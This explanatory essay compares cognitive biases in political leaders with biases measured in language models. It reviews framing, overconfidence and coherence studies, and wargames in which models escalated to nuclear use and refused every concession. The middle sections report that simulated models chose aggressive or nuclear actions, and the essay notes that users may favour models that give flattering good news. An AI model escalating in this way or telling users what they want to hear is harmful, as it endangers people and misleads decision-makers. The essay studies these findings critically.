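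Saunders tested this account on the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. The comparison is unusually useful because many of the same people advised George H.W. Bush in the first war and his son George W. Bush in the second. The elder Bush had been envoy to China, ambassador to the United Nations, director of the CIA and vice president, whereas his son had almost no foreign policy experience.

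In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush asked for a briefing on a possible offensive against Iraq. Dick Cheney, his defense secretary, and General Colin Powell first questioned the plan at length at the Pentagon. Cheney concluded that attacking with the forces then in place would be very risky, and felt obliged to make sure the president understood this. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, questioned the plan again the next day and agreed that the military was not ready. The administration drove Iraq out of Kuwait the following year but left Saddam Hussein in power, a decision Cheney supported.

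By 2003 Cheney was vice president and Powell was secretary of state. In a final briefing about two weeks before the invasion, the younger Bush asked what would happen after the war. General Tommy Franks answered that there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns, and there was little follow-up. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had gained control of postwar planning but concentrated on overthrowing Saddam with a small force, and nobody properly tested his optimistic assumptions about the aftermath. Powell, the skeptic with the most public standing, lost influence early on, and the administration later used his reputation by having him present its case to the United Nations.

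Cheney's part in both wars suggests that the same adviser can be careful under one president and careless under another. Powell said that Cheney had not changed, but that nobody in the second administration contained him. The comparison also casts doubt on groupthink, the pressure toward agreement in a close-knit group, as the main cause of the failures in 2003. The younger Bush's circle was full of rivalries and less collegial than his father's.

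However, much else differed between the two wars. Saunders acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because of the September 11 attacks, the decay within Iraq and the first war's influence on the second. The elder Bush also had a more limited aim, to expel Iraq from Kuwait. Much of the evidence comes from journalists and former officials who knew how badly the occupation had gone, which would have made them more likely to remember an unanswered question about postwar plans.

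Saunders adds that the younger Bush asked more questions before he sent extra troops to Iraq in 2007, and that he overruled powerful opponents of the plan. He had more experience by then, but he had also watched the war go badly for almost four years, and Rumsfeld had left. So we can't tell how much of this change came from experience either.

Her account also explains how a leader catches advisers' errors better than it explains how advisers catch the leader's. She cites the political scientist Stephen Wayne, who thought that the elder Bush's knowledge may have intimidated people who fundamentally disagreed with him. If Bush had been wrong about Iraq, his experience could have made the error harder to correct. Saunders proposes laboratory studies of groups whose members know that their leader is skilled at the task. The experiments by Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues varied whether a group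 had a leader, but a leader without special knowledge has little basis for checking anyone's advice.

### Procedures that supply information

*The Democratic Dilemma Among Elites* found that legislators reasoned about policy no better than the public, yet seemed to cast informed votes. The study compared legislators with a large sample of the public on what they knew about proposals' effects on government finances, what they learned about those effects from expert research, and how far their opinions of a proposal reflected its consequences.

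The legislators' initial beliefs were inaccurate and biased. After they saw expert estimates, their beliefs became more accurate and more closely related to their positions on the proposals. The researchers attributed legislators' informed votes on real bills to legislative institutions and processes.

Such a process can work where discussion fails because it adds information from someone who doesn't share the group's error. A budget analyst is like the eleventh judge in the earlier calculation. Ten legislators who all wrongly think a tax cut will pay for itself can debate it for a week without finding their mistake, but one good estimate from the analyst may correct them all. The legislators who voted on the imaginary loan program had no independent analyst to check the department's forecast.

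The evidence that procedure caused the improvement is indirect, because nobody randomly assigned bills to go through the normal process or skip it. Legislators also have more time and stronger reasons to learn about a real bill than about a question in a survey, and either could improve their votes.

The result may not carry over to war. An analyst can estimate a bill's cost from tax records and similar past laws, but the chance of winning a war is much harder to estimate, and the figures may come from the armed forces whose performance is in question. A crisis may also leave too little time for the process. Accurate information corrects mistaken beliefs more directly than it corrects biased choices. In the disease problem, participants had all the relevant numbers, and the framing still affected their choices.

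### Leaders with few checks

McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that many leaders of new or aspiring nuclear powers lack even these imperfect checks. She is concerned with personalist regimes, in which power belongs largely to one person and institutions constrain him little. Her argument has several steps:

- A personalist leader doesn't have to persuade a broad coalition, so he has less need to think a decision through.
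- He chooses advisers for loyalty rather than competence, and they rarely contradict him because they fear for their jobs or their lives.
- His success in gaining power has taught him to trust his instincts.
- Ordinary biases therefore influence his decisions more than they would influence those of a constrained leader.

Loyal advisers who repeat the leader's opinion make errors that correlate almost perfectly with his, so by the formula, consulting ten of them is hardly better than consulting none.

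Besides overconfidence, McDermott discusses three other biases. The planning fallacy is expecting a project to take less time and effort than similar ones have taken. The illusion of validity is trusting a prediction too much because the evidence makes a coherent story. The prominence effect occurs when people who need to justify a decision let the most important value, such as national security, override everything else, including enormous harm to foreigners.

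The evidence for these biases comes mostly from general psychology. In one study, people judged a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union to be more likely than a nuclear war of any kind, though the first can't be more likely because it is a case of the second. As evidence about officials, McDermott cites Friedman's survey on overconfidence. That survey did not compare regimes or test heads of government, so it can't show that personalist leaders are more biased than others.

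McDermott's evidence on leaders themselves consists of examples. The most prominent is Vladimir Putin, who, she writes, expected to win in Ukraine in three days. This fits her argument, but it doesn't establish whether he misjudged good information or frightened subordinates gave him bad information, which could mislead even an unbiased leader. She also notes that the American administration greatly underestimated Ukraine's willingness to fight, so a government with more institutional checks made part of the same mistake.

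McDermott also gives an example from a democracy. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter was planning a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, which his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed. Carter held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance could not attend. McDermott recommends asking people why they might be wrong, appointing a devil's advocate, and practicing predictions with feedback. But she acknowledges that groups can ignore a devil's advocate and that personalist leaders are the least likely to adopt these habits.

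Her argument also assumes that the missing checks would have worked, which the group experiments call into question. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer suggested that Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to restrain him. This is also an inference, because it applies results from ordinary people to a head of state. If bad information caused the forecast of a three-day war, an honest report on the Russian army might have corrected it. The same report would have done less to stop him from gambling once he saw himself as losing, because group discussion did not significantly reduce people's tendency to take risks when they face losses.

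## Whether more capable language models show fewer human biases

A version of the elite objection holds that a sufficiently capable AI system should not make the mistakes people make. Researchers can test language models much as they test politicians, but more easily, because they can ask a model the same question a hundred times. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2022 to 2024 and found that newer and larger ones made fewer errors about facts and probabilities, but that their choices between gambles became more like people's. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models in charge of simulated rival nuclear powers, which is a better test of aggression than of bias.

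### Measuring a bias in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions paired with good answers. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers train it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones.

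A language model can give different answers to the same question because it gives every possible next word a probability and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. To measure this variation, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

To measure a framing effect, a researcher might run the "200 saved" version of the disease problem 100 times and the "400 dead" version 100 times, each in a new conversation. If the model chooses the gamble in 30 runs of the first version and 70 of the second, its framing effect is 40 percentage points. Sheffer and colleagues used the same subtraction for politicians.

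The method also works for other biases, such as anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward itself. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes a test with two prompts. One asks the model what share of a budget it would give to some purpose. The other asks the same question, but first asks whether the model intends to give more than 74 percent. The researchers subtract the average answer to the first prompt from the average answer to the second and convert the difference to a score between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the model has the human bias, and a negative score means that it leans the other way.

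Asking one model the same question a hundred times is more like asking one minister a hundred times, and erasing her memory after each answer, than asking a hundred people. The result can be very precise for that model and that question but reveal little about models in general. General conclusions require testing many models on many problems.

### Problems the model has already read

Many textbooks and websites explain what people choose in the disease problem and why those choices are inconsistent. A model trained on them may repeat their content instead of working through the problem. It will look rational if it repeats the experts' verdict and biased if it repeats the typical participant's choice. Neither result is good evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar briefing paper with the same structure.

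Researchers can reduce this problem by altering the test. They might keep the structure of the disease problem but replace the epidemic with a flood that threatens 840 homes. Changing the numbers so that the remembered answer is wrong works even better. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the pair costs £1.10 and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 pence. If the pair costs £1.30 instead, the ball costs 15 pence, and a model that answers 5 has probably recalled the original. A capable model may still recognize the structure of an altered problem, so a good result on one is not conclusive.

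Studies differ in how well they guard against models recognizing the test questions. Itzhak and colleagues took most of their tests from a collection with 200 scenarios for each of 30 biases. In one scenario, the reader is a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company. Bini and colleagues kept most of their questions close to the originals, some of which are about fifty years old.

Small details of presentation can also change a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models judged moral dilemmas differently when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could no longer be accepted. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, which gave two models the same dilemmas that people had answered, notes that models may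 favor an option because of its position as well as its label.

Researchers can deal with this by swapping the order and the labels between runs and averaging the results. The problem is also less serious in a framing test than in a single dilemma. If a model picks whatever is labeled "A" 10 percentage points too often under both frames, subtracting one result from the other removes the error. In a single dilemma, the same error looks like a moral preference.

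Some biases may exist only in models. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) gives the example of a "yes-no bias" that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found when they studied moral decisions. This bias concerns the words "yes" and "no", whatever action they stand for. A test that covers only human biases would miss an error like this, so a model could pass it and still make systematic mistakes.

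### Better beliefs and more human preferences

Bini and colleagues tested twelve language models on sixteen questions from the psychology of judgment, with 100 runs per question. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and six concerned preferences, such as choices between gambles. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or neither.

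One of the preference questions closely resembles the disease problem. In the first version, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs.

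The table shows the percentage of rational answers from the four most advanced large models in the study on six of the sixteen questions.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gamble as gain or loss (preference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Loss aversion (preference) | 100 | 34 | 12 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion (preference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conjunction fallacy (belief) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
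| Anchoring (belief) | 100 | 43 | 100 | 0 |
| Excess certainty (belief) | 51 | 99 | 100 | 0 |

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. The conjunction fallacy is judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it, as people did when they thought a nuclear war with a particular cause was more likely than a nuclear war from any cause.

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. None of the four models gave mostly rational answers to more than three of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave them to none.

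As models improved, their answers also became more rational on belief questions but less rational on preference questions. The four models in the table were 41 percentage points more likely than older models to answer belief questions rationally, but 23 points less likely to do so on preference questions. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, they were 24 points more likely to be rational about beliefs and 33 points less likely about preferences.

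Earlier results partly fit this pattern. Bini and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models, made economic choices more rationally than people did. Dentella and colleagues cite another 2023 study as evidence that newer models show fewer cognitive biases. These findings are compatible if the result depends on the kind of bias tested.

Part of the split could come from training on text that discusses these questions. Belief questions, such as those that test for the conjunction fallacy, have correct answers, which textbooks give. Discussions of the preference questions focus more on what people choose. A model that has learned more of this literature might therefore reproduce the correct answers about beliefs and the typical human choices between gambles.

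The comparison by size is also hard to interpret. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but their own table lists a slightly higher score for GPT-4o on a broad test of knowledge (88.7 against 86.5), so it isn't necessarily the less capable model. With only six preference questions, one unusual question could also shift the average a good deal.

Tests on less familiar material support the finding on beliefs better than the one on preferences. Bini and colleagues had models forecast newly simulated series of numbers, which no model could have memorized, and the larger models again did better. To study preferences, they showed models price charts of 1,000 stocks and asked how much the models would invest in each. People in an earlier experiment had invested more when the most eye-catching movements on the chart were gains. Larger models leaned further in this direction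 than smaller ones, but the estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were still close to zero or slightly negative, so these two models did not clearly share the human bias.

### What counts as a mistake

It is easier to show that a belief is mistaken than that a preference is. An estimate that a state has a 70 percent chance of winning can be too high, whatever the state wants. A dislike of unknown odds is harder to call a mistake if the person accepts its consequences. In their scoring, Bini and colleagues assume that a rational investor dislikes risk, which is a judgment about preferences. They would not class a model as rational if it took the gamble in both versions of the $1,500 question, even though its choices would be consistent.

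Dentella and colleagues question whether developers should remove cognitive biases from models. They argue that human shortcuts often work well and that removing one requires deciding what should replace it. In their example, a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one. A car with a bias toward inaction stays on course. Correcting that bias doesn't make the car neutral, because it requires choosing an answer to a moral question.

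They also defend responding to framing. A doctor may describe a treatment positively after considering the alternatives, so a patient who responds to that description may be taking a reasonable hint. This argument is strongest when the speaker's choice of words carries information. It doesn't apply to the disease problem, in which a researcher assigns the wording at random, or to an adviser who chooses a description to get the decision he wants.

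The argument is weakest for beliefs. If a government's model overestimates the strength of that government's army, there can be no settlement both sides would accept, even though nobody has made a questionable moral choice. For theories of war, the improvement on belief questions is therefore the more encouraging half of Bini and colleagues' results, although the preference for gambling to avoid a loss can also prevent a settlement.

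### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues tried to reduce the biases by changing the prompt. One version told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility theory. Across the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 points on questions about beliefs, though the effect on beliefs was only weakly significant. Telling the models to think like ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preferences by about 4 points.

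For the three questions based on prospect theory, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the investor prompt, but this brought no significant improvement. They then replaced the procedure with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. With this version, rational answers were 29 points lower than with the simple investor prompt, and human-like answers were 20 points higher.

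Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The models may instead have imitated the human behavior described in the summary. If so, a model might also reproduce biases described in its training data, and tests that use famous problems would then overstate how human-like its preferences are.

Models also reported whether each answer relied more on intuition or on analysis and calculation. Rational answers to preference questions were about 40 points more common when the model reported analysis. This doesn't prove that analysis caused the better answers, because a model's report about its reasoning may not match how it produced the answer. But it raises the question of how well reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, would do. All twelve models in the study predate them. A reasoning model might detect that both versions of the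 $1,500 question are the same, especially when one prompt contains both, as in this study. Success on that prompt would be weaker evidence of how the model would handle a briefing that presents only one version.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more training data and computing power improve their beliefs. They did not test either explanation. Itzhak and colleagues tested the related question of whether a model's biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning.

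The researchers used two models with publicly available training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have 7 billion and 11 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Each model normally came with its own fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned each model on both datasets, repeated every combination three times with different random settings, and measured 32 biases.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that the fine-tuning data did not determine the biases. For example, standard fine-tuning had moved T5 and OLMo in opposite directions on a test of belief bias (favoring arguments with believable conclusions). T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most T5 versions still had positive scores and most OLMo versions still had negative ones. The researchers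 found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral, which other developers had fine-tuned.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning affects how they appear. The belief-bias scores fit this account, since both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. However, grouping models by pretraining scored only 0.10 on a measure that reaches 1 when groups are completely distinct, compared with 0.03 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.01 for random groups. Pretraining mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but neither accounted for most of the differences between models.

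The experiment also can't settle Bini and colleagues' suggestion about human feedback, because it fine-tuned the models on instructions and answers rather than people's ratings. OLMo and T5 differ in both design and pretraining data, so either could explain their different biases. Both are also far smaller than leading commercial models.

Chance also affected the results. With the same model and data, some biases almost disappeared under one random setting and were much stronger under another. A single measurement of one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the next version, even if that version is no more capable.

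### Forecasts and confidence

Bini and colleagues used simulated series to test for a common human error, reading too much into the latest event. Each value kept a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the average, plus random noise. If that share is 0.2 and the last value was 50 points above average, the best forecast is 10 points above average. Someone who thinks the share is 0.6 will predict 30 points above. A general who wins one battle and expects the next to go nearly as well may be making the same mistake.

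The researchers showed models a chart of 40 past values and asked for forecasts, adding a new value each round. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the best forecasts when predicting one step ahead, while their smaller versions made the human error. But the larger models also made this error when predicting five steps ahead. More information about how the series worked made their short-term forecasts worse, although it had not affected people in the original experiment.

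A model can forecast accurately and still be overconfident, so calibration has to be tested separately. Two of Bini and colleagues' belief questions concerned overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus almost always answered both rationally, and Llama 3 70B never did. GPT-4 did not overrate its own performance, but it was too certain of its answers about half the time. The question about excess certainty used general knowledge, which models have in abundance, so good calibration on it doesn't guarantee good calibration about the outcome of a war.

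Forecasting real events is a harder test, and it has a similar recognition problem. If an election took place before a model's training data ended, the model may reproduce the result from that data instead of forecasting it. For a fair comparison, models and human forecasters must answer the same questions before the events happen, with access to the same news. Researchers can then compare their Brier scores.

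Published results on forecasting are mixed. Bini and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which ChatGPT's forecasts of stock returns contained biases common among people. A 2024 study by Schoenegger, Park, Karger and Tetlock found that assistants based on language models improved people's forecasts. An assistant can help people even if its own forecasts are poorly calibrated, for example by supplying facts they had overlooked.

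### Simulated teams and human experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models directly with the kind of people the elite objection concerns. They recruited 214 national security experts and organized them into 48 teams, which advised the American president in a fictional crisis where a carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. After the first round of decisions, a new American AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the teams had to recommend a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same materials and simulated teams of players, including their discussions.

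The newer models were less like the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. But the researchers had designed the crisis to have no best response, so differing from the experts was not necessarily an error, and the experts might have been biased themselves.

The experiment also varied the AI weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and whether China seemed to want escalation. Only China's apparent stance significantly affected the choices of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. The newer models chose different actions from the experts but responded to the same factor. This resembles Kertzer's distinction between gaps in attitudes and gaps in decision-making, although varying these factors did not test for a recognized bias.

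The models' aggression also varied. In the first round, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. Payne later summarized the study as finding models significantly more aggressive than people, but Lamparth and colleagues claim only that models "can be more aggressive".

Longer simulated discussions generally led to more aggressive choices, but describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" had no significant effect. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, so a government that consulted such a team would get little independent judgment.

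Lamparth and colleagues mention that when the American military replaced human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" but led to more use of nuclear weapons. A less biased player can still be more dangerous if its goals and rules favor escalation.

### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

Payne used more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), though newer versions have since replaced them. They played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action at the same time as its opponent. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each action a score from −95 to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions.

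The predictions are the closest the study comes to measuring a bias in beliefs. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages combine forecasts that were too high with others that were too low, so they don't show whether a model was biased in one direction. When the direction of the errors is counted, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be 43 points less aggressive than they were on average, Gemini expected them to be 55 points more aggressive, and Claude was nearly unbiased.

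The three models therefore did not share a bias, and two of them erred in opposite directions. Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three, but this figure covers only the cases in which they underestimated an opponent, so any forecaster who sometimes underestimates opponents would look optimistic.

These scores also depend on how Payne numbered the actions, since the gap between two neighboring actions could be small or very large. They measure only accuracy, but the models also stated their confidence in each forecast, so a researcher could test calibration too.

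The most dramatic errors occurred in games with a deadline. In one of them, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a major nuclear attack. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and predicted a large conventional attack. The forecast was badly wrong but not clearly biased, because a sensible observer might have made the same prediction after that much restraint.

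GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest escalation score in each game rose from 175 to 900. Payne attributes this to "temporal framing", but it is not the kind of framing effect tested in experiments on politicians, because a deadline changes the situation and not just its description. A player about to lose for good has less reason to hold back than one with twenty turns left to recover.

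GPT-5.2's late attacks resemble people's preference for gambling when they face a certain loss, but they could also be rational for a player whose only goal is to avoid losing the game. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. To test for a framing bias, a researcher could give models the same position and deadline, and describe a proposed settlement to some as keeping 60 percent of the territory and to others as losing 40 percent.

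At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

A refusal to concede would matter a great deal in the bargaining model, because a settlement usually requires one side to accept less than it wants. But the games don't show whether the refusal came from a bias, the models' training or their assigned roles. Some leaders' scenarios included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to attack. One of the two leaders also had a risk-tolerant style by design.

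Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but the leaders in that history faced real destruction, while the models were playing a game that one side could win. No people played these scenarios, so the study can't show whether students or generals given the same instructions would have been more restrained.

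## The argument from elites to AI agents, premise by premise

A defender of rationalist theory can extend the elite objection to AI agents in four steps:

1. Political elites escape laboratory biases because they are able, practiced and selected for their work.
2. Advanced AI agents will be more able, more practiced and more strictly selected than any politician.
3. Advanced AI agents will therefore escape these biases too.
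4. Rationalist theories of war will therefore predict when such agents fight.

The experiments on politicians and officials are evidence against the first premise for several biases. Framing affected legislators in three countries about as much as it affected citizens, and NATO officials were about as overconfident as an online sample. Elites did better at anticipating other players, so the premise may hold for some skills.

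The analogy can work only for biases that elites lack because of ability, practice or selection. If American policy elites were more patient than students only because they were richer, for example, their patience would give no reason to expect an AI agent to be patient.

### Practice and selection in models and leaders

The second step is plausible for many kinds of work. A developer can give a model millions of programming problems, check each answer automatically within seconds, and adjust the model toward the answers that passed. These conditions are close to ideal for learning, but neither leaders nor models have them in real crises.

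Developers could let a model play a hundred thousand simulated crises instead. The model would learn what wins in the simulator and absorb the programmers' assumptions about how often attacks succeed, so its estimates might be well calibrated for simulated armies but not for real ones. Simulated contests can also teach dangerous goals. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Martin and DiGiovanni, points out that some training rewards agents for beating their opponents rather than for doing well. Such an agent gains from harming its opponents even if it also harms itself.

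Selection also works differently, because voters mostly see speeches, whereas a developer can compare thousands of answers from two versions of a model and release the better one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, expects human work, commercial pressure and help from AI systems to make later systems more competent. But selection removes a bias only if somebody notices the harm it does. A programmer soon notices broken code, but a minister who asks a model about her army's chances may wait years to learn whether it was right, and meanwhile she may prefer a model that gives her good news. Users like her would select for overconfidence, as contests for office may.

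Models also learn from human text, which contains people's errors as well as their corrections. Training can therefore add biases as well as remove them. The advanced models that Bini and colleagues tested chose between gambles much as people do. Clifton raises a related problem with models that infer what people want from how they behave. Such a model may fail to correct for a bias that makes people quicker to fight than they would be on reflection.

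Copies of one model share its errors, but whether a shared error prevents a deal depends on the error. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1 and the odds are even, so both sides would accept any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. If both governments consult copies of a model that overrates A's chance by 0.1, the acceptable shares run from 0.5 to 0.7. A deal is still possible, though B may get a worse one than it should. If the model instead overrates the chances of whichever government consults it by 0.15, A believes its chance is 0.65 and B believes A's chance is 0.35. The difference of 0.3 is larger than the combined costs of war, 0.2, so no deal is possible.

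### Testing and correcting a model

AI models are much easier to test than political leaders. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested whether 15 models gave coherent probabilities, meaning probabilities that are consistent with one another. The test used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them. A person or model is open to a Dutch book exactly when its probabilities are incoherent.

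The researchers asked models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave a small fall a 40.00 percent chance and a small rise a 38.33 percent chance, but gave an 81.67 percent chance that one or the other would happen. Someone betting at these odds could buy two $100 tickets, one on a small fall and one on a small rise, for a total of $78.33, and sell a $100 ticket on either happening for $81.67. The payouts cancel out, which leaves a certain profit of $3.34.

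The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 percent of the amount staked for the most coherent model and 20 percent for the least coherent. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although some models' training data may have included the stock prices. The officials in Friedman's survey made a similar error when they judged contradictory statements.

This method doesn't require waiting for the outcome, so researchers could use it on a model's forecasts during a crisis. Developers could then retrain the model, which would correct every copy that used the new version. But the correction might be narrow. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) predicts that a model trained to avoid inconsistencies up to a certain level of complexity will also avoid new inconsistencies at that level, but not more complex ones. This is still only a prediction, but if it is right, crises will be a hard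 case because they link many uncertain events. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when their questions linked two stocks or several days.

Greater capability doesn't reliably make models more consistent either. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable. To invent an example, the versions might describe a treaty with weaker or stronger inspections. They had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative.

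Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed this test in 25 percent of cases, the medium one in 54 percent and the largest in 41 percent. With reasoning, the rates were 58, 74 and 59 percent. Reasoning helped every model, but the largest was less coherent than the medium one in both conditions. The test is strict, since one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, and it doesn't measure framing or overconfidence. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that a more capable agent will have more consistent preferences.

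### Errors without a human counterpart

The third step concerns only laboratory biases, but the fourth requires AI agents to be free of other serious errors, including ones that people don't make, such as the yes-no bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a clear difference between coherence about the economic content of a choice and indifference to features that should have no economic effect. A model might therefore weigh risks and rewards consistently and still respond to the way a menu labels them. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, irrelevant details in a prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times more incoherent. Incoherence also rose when they added a relevant news headline about the company, and even when they told the model to start from the frequencies of past returns.

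A rival could exploit such errors more systematically than human ones. Someone with a copy of the other side's model could rehearse a negotiation with it a thousand times, varying the wording, and then use the version that worked best, which a diplomat can't do with a foreign minister. Bales notes that access to an AI system's source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely.

### The case from exploitation

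Another argument for rational AI, which doesn't depend on politicians, goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued that self-improving systems will want to be rational because irrational ones waste resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), where a person with circular preferences in pizza pays a penny and ends up with the slice she started with.

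The same reasoning applies to the common ratio effect, an error researchers have tested for in politicians. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes someone who prefers a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million, but prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. She holds the 10 percent chance of $1 million and pays a penny to exchange it for the 9 percent chance of $5 million. The draw has two stages, and in the first she has a 90 percent chance of losing, whichever gamble she holds. If she survives, her original gamble has become a certain $1 million and her new one a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to switch back. She has then spent two pennies to hold the gamble she started with, and if she loses in the first stage, she has spent one penny for nothing.

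Omohundro argued that rivals have an incentive to find such weaknesses and profit from them, which pushes agents toward rationality. A self-improving AI could also look for and remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. If this is right, advanced AI agents could be rational even if every politician is biased.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems cited for this view prove it. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, but their theorem does not show that an agent will lose anything by violating them.

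Thornley's main target is completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a state has no preference between a province and a trade treaty, and losing one village from the province would not change this. It might give up the province for the treaty, then give up the treaty for the province without the village, and end up worse off than when it started. The state can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent can follow this rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can plan ahead. Such an agent avoids the loss without maximizing expected utility.

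A follow-up essay, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, claims to disprove the general claim. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave, but he finds a gap elsewhere. An agent might pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of catastrophe, which may be unwise but isn't a certain loss.

These objections weaken the claim that advanced agents must maximize expected utility. They are weaker against the narrower claim that agents will stop acting on circular preferences, and incomplete preferences aren't a laboratory bias anyway. For theories of war, the more serious problem is that a coherent agent can still be overconfident. Suppose A's leader puts A's chance of winning at 65 percent and B's at 35 percent. Her estimates add up to 100 percent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her, even if each side's true chance is 50 percent.

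A bookmaker could still profit by betting against two such leaders at once. If B's leader puts B's chance of winning at 60 percent, the bookmaker could sell A's leader a ticket for $65 that pays $100 if A wins, and sell B's leader a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if B wins. The bookmaker collects $125 and pays out $100 whoever wins, so the leaders lose $25 between them. Each leader's probabilities are coherent, so neither would find an error by checking only their own numbers.

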